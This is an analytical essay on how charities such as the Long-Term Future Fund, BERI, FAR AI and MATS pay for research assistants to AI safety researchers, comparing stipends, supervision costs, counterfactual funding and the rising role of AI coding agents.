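For two other stipends, Gleave assessed the assistants themselves. Benedikt Hoeltgen had published several philosophy papers as an undergraduate and then switched to machine learning. Gleave expected ten months with Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner in Yarin Gal's Oxford group to help him get into a top PhD programme. Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, was new to AI strategy, but Gleave thought a first-class degree and a course on AI safety gave Ho a good chance of making progress on the question of how fast AI takeoff would be, working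 with Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Gleave could judge the promise of both assistants without knowing whether either would save a senior researcher any time.

The fund could also start with a small grant and see how the recipient did before giving more. Max Kaufmann received $7,000 in April 2022 for technical alignment research, then $20,000 that November to cover four months of a year spent testing whether research was a good fit. The $45,000 grant to work with Owain Evans and others followed in March 2023. By then the managers could consider a year of Kaufmann's work as well as Evans's willingness to supervise Kaufmann.

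Bilal Chughtai's two grants came much closer together. The first, $48,084 in August 2023, paid for six months on a project with Alan Cooney, supervised by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. They wanted to publish a conference paper on how work is divided among a language model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The second grant, for research with David Bau as mentor, came only two months later, so it is better evidence of Chughtai's ability to attract another senior mentor than of what the first project had achieved.

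These are selected cases with no comparison group. All of these people had impressed a researcher or a fund manager before the grant, and many would probably have found another way into the field. The payout reports mostly record what fund managers hoped for when they made the grants. A fair test would compare these people with similar applicants whom the fund turned down, or who took a stipend to work alone, but the fund has not published one.

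### Teaching uses the time the grant is meant to save

The two aims conflict when choosing tasks. An established researcher saves the most time by handing over routine work that needs little explanation, but an assistant learns little from this work after the first few weeks. Assistants learn much more by choosing the next experiment, defending the choice and writing up the result, but beginners will do all of these badly at first, and someone experienced has to explain why.

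Bernardi's grant covered eight months, or about 35 weeks. If Cohen had given him one hour a week, as Hubinger gave Shimi, and Cohen's time was worth $200 an hour, the teaching would have cost $7,000. At four hours a week it would have cost $28,000, almost as much as Bernardi's $28,320 stipend. By the calculation in the previous section, close teaching can therefore double the cost of an assistant, and only the assistant's later career can make up for it.

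The conflict is weakest when the senior researcher needs work that the assistant can mostly take charge of. Cohen wanted a demonstration of his theory, and the camp team had to invent a new algorithm to provide it. They learned more than they would have by tidying his code, and he got a result he might never have produced alone. Even so, the assistant who cared most about theory spent his grant on the practical side of the project.

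The Eziz apprenticeship should be judged as training, with any help to Wentworth as a bonus. Habryka's note describes it as a way to get more people working with Wentworth and mentions no task that Wentworth needed to hand over. The grants for engineers at CHAI should be judged mainly by how much they helped the researchers, since Hubinger argued that they would spare researchers from engineering and hardly mentioned what the engineers would learn.

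### What assistants earn

The fund's rule of thumb, to pay 30% less than industry, was a compromise. Habryka, who used it as an anchor, explained in the April 2023 report that lower stipends would push talented people into industry, while higher ones would attract people who expected little supervision and could get away with little visible progress. Managers estimated what an applicant could earn for similar work in the same place and compared 70% of that figure with the request. They paid what the applicant had asked for if the two were close. Otherwise, they were readier to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so applicants who asked for little could receive less than the rule suggested.

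A stipend is also worth less than a salary of the same size. Habryka thought self-employed people should get roughly 20 to 40% more, to pay for costs an employer would otherwise cover. By that measure, a $70,000 stipend equals a salary of about $50,000 to $58,000.

The table shows seven stipends as yearly rates. It includes Zachary Furman, who did his own research in Daniel Murfet's group in Melbourne, because the open call was also about that group's work.

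| Grantee | Awarded | Stipend | Months | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho | 2021 | $4,800 | 3 | $19,200 |
| Benedikt Hoeltgen | 2021 | $19,020 | 10 | $22,800 |
| James Bernardi | 2021 | $28,320 | 8 | $42,500 |
| Aysajan Eziz | 2021 | $45,000 | 9 | $60,000 |
| Max Kaufmann (third grant) | 2023 | $45,000 | 9 | $60,000 |
| Zachary Furman | 2023 | $40,000 | 6 | $80,000 |
| Bilal Chughtai (first grant) | 2023 | $48,084 | 6 | $96,200 |

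The stipends vary widely, and experience and local wages can explain only some of the variation. Ho and Hoeltgen may have had other income or worked part-time; the fund did not publish hours. Pay also seems to have risen between 2021 and 2023, though seven stipends are too few to be sure.

The sharpest public complaints about assistants' pay concern the open call, which offered contractors $35,000 a year, or $17.50 an hour, with no promise of a job afterwards. One reader said they would have applied at around $50 an hour, and calculated that the offered rate was about 76% below the minimum for a machine learning engineer at Google. Another put that minimum at a base salary of $133,000. The fund's rule would reduce this to about $93,000, close to the hourly rate the first reader wanted.

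The organisers replied that academia was the fairer comparison, that mentorship and training were part of the reward, and that they paid themselves even less. They expected to hire mostly outside the United States, and a reader in Thailand agreed that the money would go far there. But a doctoral student on about $40,000 a year objected that a PhD provides a credential recognised worldwide and the backing of a university's name, and the assistants would get neither. The objection is fair, and it also applies to most of the fund's stipends. Hoeltgen could at least point to an Oxford group, but Eziz's reference would come from an independent researcher who is little known outside AI safety.

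The LTFF was probably not responsible for the low pay. The project's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects, listed no other secured funding and two applications to other funders, neither of which was the LTFF. The organisers later formed a research group called Timaeus, whose *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* describes the 2023 research as supported by Manifund. In October 2023, when the organisers wanted their assistants to start, the LTFF paid Furman directly at more than twice the project's rate.

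In 2025, Timaeus advertised a full-time research engineer's job at $70,000 to $140,000 a year, two to four times what it had offered assistants two years earlier (Timaeus, 2025). An engineer is a more senior hire, but anyone with the skills to be a useful assistant could aim for such a job instead, so an assistant's mentorship would have to be very good to make up for the lower pay.

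## Would someone else pay, and are there better ways to get the help?

A grant for an assistant achieves little if the researcher's employer would have hired the same person anyway. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) generally tried not to pay for things an employer should cover. Its November 2020 report gives bad incentives as the reason, presumably because a university that can count on a charity to pay for assistants will stop budgeting for them. The fund made an exception for Sam Clarke's moving costs.

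Charlie Rogers-Smith, whose case was less clear, wanted to spend a year doing research at Oxford with Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and their supervisor, Yarin Gal, while applying for PhDs. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, the managers believed Gal's group could pay for this and Gal was better placed to judge the proposal, but a decision would take time. They gave $7,900 as "bridge funding" so Rogers-Smith could settle the plan with Gal or find another position. If Gal would have paid anyway, the fund lost only a small sum.

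Timing was also the deciding factor in a $9,798 grant to Mrinank Sharma, an Oxford doctoral student whom a COVID-19 research team at Imperial College London had invited to work with them. Asya Bergal thought the fund should hesitate to pay for work that funders with near-term goals would support, but she didn't know of any that would fund this work on short notice.

The fund had other ways to avoid duplicating outside funding. Richard Ngo, who had missed the normal funding deadline for a Cambridge PhD, received up to $150,000 and was to return some of it if his other funding applications succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report that when an anonymous biosecurity researcher found outside money during the evaluation, the fund paid only the remaining $17,000. Both arrangements would work for an assistant whose university might pay later.

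### Money that moves

When an organisation can spend its own money freely, it is harder for a funder to avoid paying for work the organisation would have funded anyway. Conjecture, an AI safety organisation, asked for $72,827 to hold a two-day workshop in Japan for about 40 researchers. Caleb Parikh, the fund manager in charge, explains in the report by Bergal and colleagues that organisations have an incentive to show funders their most attractive projects, which they would often have paid for themselves, and then spend the money they save on something less valuable. Parikh also worried about giving Conjecture more influence. The fund still made the grant, although because of both concerns Parikh treated it as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, without claiming that the figure was particularly reliable.

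The same reasoning applies to assistants. Let *p* be the chance that a research group would have hired the assistant with its own money, and *v* the value of what it buys with that money instead, as a share of the assistant's value. The grant then achieves

1 − *p*(1 − *v*)

of what it appears to achieve. If *p* and *v* are both one half, the grant keeps 75% of its apparent value, and the assistant who cost $156 per hour gained in the earlier example really costs $208. If the group was 90% likely to hire anyway and spends the money on something worth a sixth as much, the grant keeps only a quarter of its value, and the cost rises to $624. Even for an outstanding researcher, that is well above the $400 that Adam Gleave's scale would weakly support.

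CHAI is the most obvious candidate for such a discount. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, also recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, so the LTFF was not the only donor willing to pay for them. But the discount disappears if CHAI would have spent its own money almost as well. Oliver Habryka evaluated the LTFF's 2020 grant mainly as unrestricted support, so he had in effect already considered whether CHAI's work as a whole deserved the money.

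The objection is weaker for a stipend like Aysajan Eziz's. John Wentworth was an independent researcher, so he had no university budget from which to hire Eziz, though another donor might have paid.

A university may also have the money but be unable to spend it in time. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI's director wrote in a forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022), that BERI could hire a research assistant for a month on two days' notice. The director also mentioned paying contractors abroad and buying from suppliers that a university doesn't support.

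In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 of the people it had helped, and 28 replied. On average, they said 35% of the projects BERI helped with would not have happened otherwise, and another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time. These figures are probably too favourable, because the help was free and people who liked it had more reason to answer. They also cover all of BERI's services, including purchases. Still, the answers suggest that projects would more often have been delayed than lost, so Rogers-Smith's bridge grant may be a better model than a full year's pay when a university is slow but willing.

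### Organisations that employ the assistant

BERI (2017), an early funding proposal, explains how the charity hires for a university group. A researcher brings BERI a task that nobody in the group has time for. BERI's executive director considers how much the task matters and whether the researcher could get it done without BERI. If the task passes, BERI tries out a contractor on a small project, typically for two months, and may need to try several people. A contractor who does well gets a longer engagement.

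A researcher who hires an assistant through BERI avoids the university's hiring process and can end the arrangement early if the assistant is a bad fit. The researcher still has to supervise the assistant day to day, because BERI's staff and contractors work inside the research groups. BERI's small core team runs the hiring rounds and handles payments and purchases. Its deputy director reported spending about 35% of the job on such direct help.

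The proposal gives another reason to hire from outside. Young academics advance mainly by writing papers, so they gain little from cleaning up software or reproducing an old result, whereas an engineer who wants a job in industry can show that work to employers. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student at Berkeley, created CHAI's website and managed it until BERI's web developer took over. She said that the developer usually finished requests the same day and needed almost no oversight. But a website is much easier to hand over than an experiment, and BERI was using her testimonial to ask for money. BERI considered recording how many hours it saved researchers, but it planned to share the figures only with funders.

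BERI has grown since then, and in 2026 it reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants for 2025. It was hiring an assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics safety lab at Princeton, to help with research operations, publications and outreach. The job paid $35 to $50 an hour for ten hours a week, or about $9,100 to $13,000 over the first six months. BERI expected to extend the contract only if fundraising succeeded. An employing organisation therefore still needs a funder, and the LTFF sometimes was one, as with the engineers at CHAI.

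FAR AI began in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, with a similar purpose. Its founders, including Gleave, had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution or hiring process to bring them in. The fund described BERI's service as operations and its own as "a technical team". BERI mostly hired people its partners asked for, while FAR recruited, trained and managed its own engineers. FAR offered the engineers $50 to $100 an hour for six to twelve months. It did not charge the researchers they helped, though it planned to charge heavy users at cost.

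This arrangement could relieve a busy researcher of more supervision, but at first it mainly helped FAR's own leaders. Fund for Alignment Research's job advertisement *Operations Manager* (2022) lists the equivalent of six full-time staff and four core partners: Gleave, Ethan Perez, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. All four also led FAR. Collaborations with professors at Berkeley and Cambridge were still at the trial stage. Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for Perez to hire four engineers through FAR, or about $106,000 per engineer including equipment, but he still had to supervise them.

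FAR AI has since become a research organisation with its own agenda. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also planned a governance team, more events, and fellowships for at least 20 people a year. The plans don't include providing engineers to outside researchers. FAR's leaders may have found that a good technical team achieves more on a shared agenda than on a series of other people's projects. A professor who only wants to borrow an engineer is now closer to BERI's usual customer than to FAR's.

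FAR also administered an LTFF grant that paid for a specific task instead of an assistant's time. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to work with outside writers on turning their research on steering language models into an academic publication. They had already done most of the research and described it online. Zhang and colleagues report that the managers hoped this could become a way to publish good work without taking much of senior researchers' time. Paying for a task requires less supervision than hiring an assistant for a year, but it only works when the researcher can specify the task in advance.

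### Programmes that supply juniors in groups

MATS does much of the work of finding assistants for researchers. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022, when the program lasted eight weeks and had seven mentors, including Wentworth and the fund manager Evan Hubinger. That was about $45,000 per mentor, the same as Eziz's stipend, though MATS may have had other donors.

Parikh supported MATS mainly because juniors had few chances to try alignment research. They often found mentors through cold emails or chance meetings at conferences, which favoured people who already had contacts. MATS had many more qualified applicants than places. Parikh wondered why research organisations didn't run larger internships themselves, and guessed that MATS was much better at supporting participants than an organisation running its first small programme would be. But MATS fellows had fewer natural routes into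 a managed job than interns did.

MATS's *Naci Cankaya*, a profile of a former fellow, reports that by summer 2025 the programme had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and that 115 prospective mentors had applied. Willing mentors were evidently less scarce than in 2021, at least for a programme that found and paid the junior researchers. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

Help through MATS is expensive. For the 12-week programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or up to $16,000 a month for technical work. At the maximum budgets, the three-month total is $43,200, or $67,200 for technical work, before housing, meals, travel and staff. The LTFF paid Max Kaufmann $45,000 for nine months. Much of the difference is computing, which Kaufmann's stipend may not have covered. MATS also provides a group of peers and an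 office.

MATS has better evidence on careers than the LTFF does. It says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years. But 24% of participants in winter 2023–24 said they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said they would have done it with one. MATS had also accepted only 15% of its 429 applicants, so its fellows might have done well elsewhere.

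The same cohort provides the best available evidence on what mentors gain and lose. MATS found that 95% of mentors would have taken time from their own projects to mentor an additional scholar. Mentors still rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.2 out of 10. Their most common reasons for valuing it included helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors and making progress on their own projects. So a senior researcher can find mentoring worthwhile even without a net gain in research time.

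MATS tries to reduce that burden with research managers, who meet the fellows, help them plan and pass problems on to the mentors. The median mentor with a research manager reported gaining four productive hours over ten weeks and valued the service at $3,000. MATS calculated an average value of $690 an hour among mentors who gained any time. That is well above the usual limit on Gleave's scale, but few mentors answered, none had to pay, and some of the value came from benefits other than time.

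MATS is also too slow for a researcher who needs help next week. Applications for the January 2027 cohort closed on September 6, more than four months before it starts. Applicants complete tests or short proposals, mentors often interview them, and the two sides are then matched using their rankings of each other. This gives mentors a far wider choice than Michael Cohen had.

Many mentors now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a charity pays a fellow mainly to speed up an AI company's research, the company should be paying instead. Charitable money is easier to justify when the main purpose is to train the fellow or when the mentor has no rich employer. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, which avoids this problem but does little for a university professor who needs an assistant.

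### What is left for a human assistant?

AI agents can now do much of the programming that CHAI wanted engineers for in 2020 and 2021. In 2022, the LTFF gave Logan Smith, Jan Kirchner and Jacques Thibodeau a total of $72,000 for early projects on language model tools or data to help alignment researchers.

Somebody still has to choose each experiment and check the result, which can limit how much research gets done even when AI speeds up the coding. Suppose an experiment takes 15 hours, with 10 spent on coding and 5 on choosing the test and checking the result. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the experiment takes 6 hours, a 2.5-fold speedup. Even if the coding were instant, the experiment would still take 5 hours, so the speedup could be at most threefold. If the researcher uses the saved time to run more experiments, there will also be more results to check.

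Mistakes may be harder to catch in research than in ordinary software, because a faulty experiment can still produce a believable number. Users complain when an app crashes, but a safety test can measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

For a researcher who mainly needs routine code, buying more AI use is now the obvious first step. It requires no recruitment, and the researcher can stop as soon as it no longer helps. A human assistant is worth adding if they can take over some of the checking, or if the job involves dealing with people and institutions, as much of the Princeton assistant's does. But an assistant who can spot a subtle mistake in an experiment is already close to being a researcher. Beginners used to develop that skill partly by writing routine code, so a grant meant to train them may have to pay for work that an AI agent could do faster.

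Organisations were still paying for people in 2026. FAR AI planned to double its research staff, and MATS added a third yearly cohort. MATS's maximum computing budget for a technical fellow is two and a half times the stipend, which suggests that it sees people and computing as complements. It is unknown how much of that budget fellows spend on AI agents rather than on running experiments.

The table compares the four options. The examples come from different years and jobs, so the costs are only a rough guide.

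| | Individual grant | Employing organisation | Mentoring programme | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | $45,000 for Kaufmann's nine months | $35–50 an hour for BERI's Princeton assistant; $50–100 for FAR's engineers in 2022 | $43,200–67,200 per MATS fellow for 12 weeks at maximum computing budgets, plus housing and staff | Usage fees, plus the researcher's checking time |
| **Who supervises** | The established researcher | The research group at BERI; FAR managed its own team | The mentor, with help from a research manager | The researcher, or an assistant able to check the work |
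| **Speed** | Median reply of 29 days from the LTFF in 2022–23 | Two days' notice at best for a short BERI job; longer with a full search | More than four months from MATS's deadline to the start | Almost immediate, but checking can cause delays |
| **Training value** | High if the researcher has time to teach | Useful experience, but the project usually comes first | High, and the programme's main purpose | None by themselves; can remove tasks beginners learn from |
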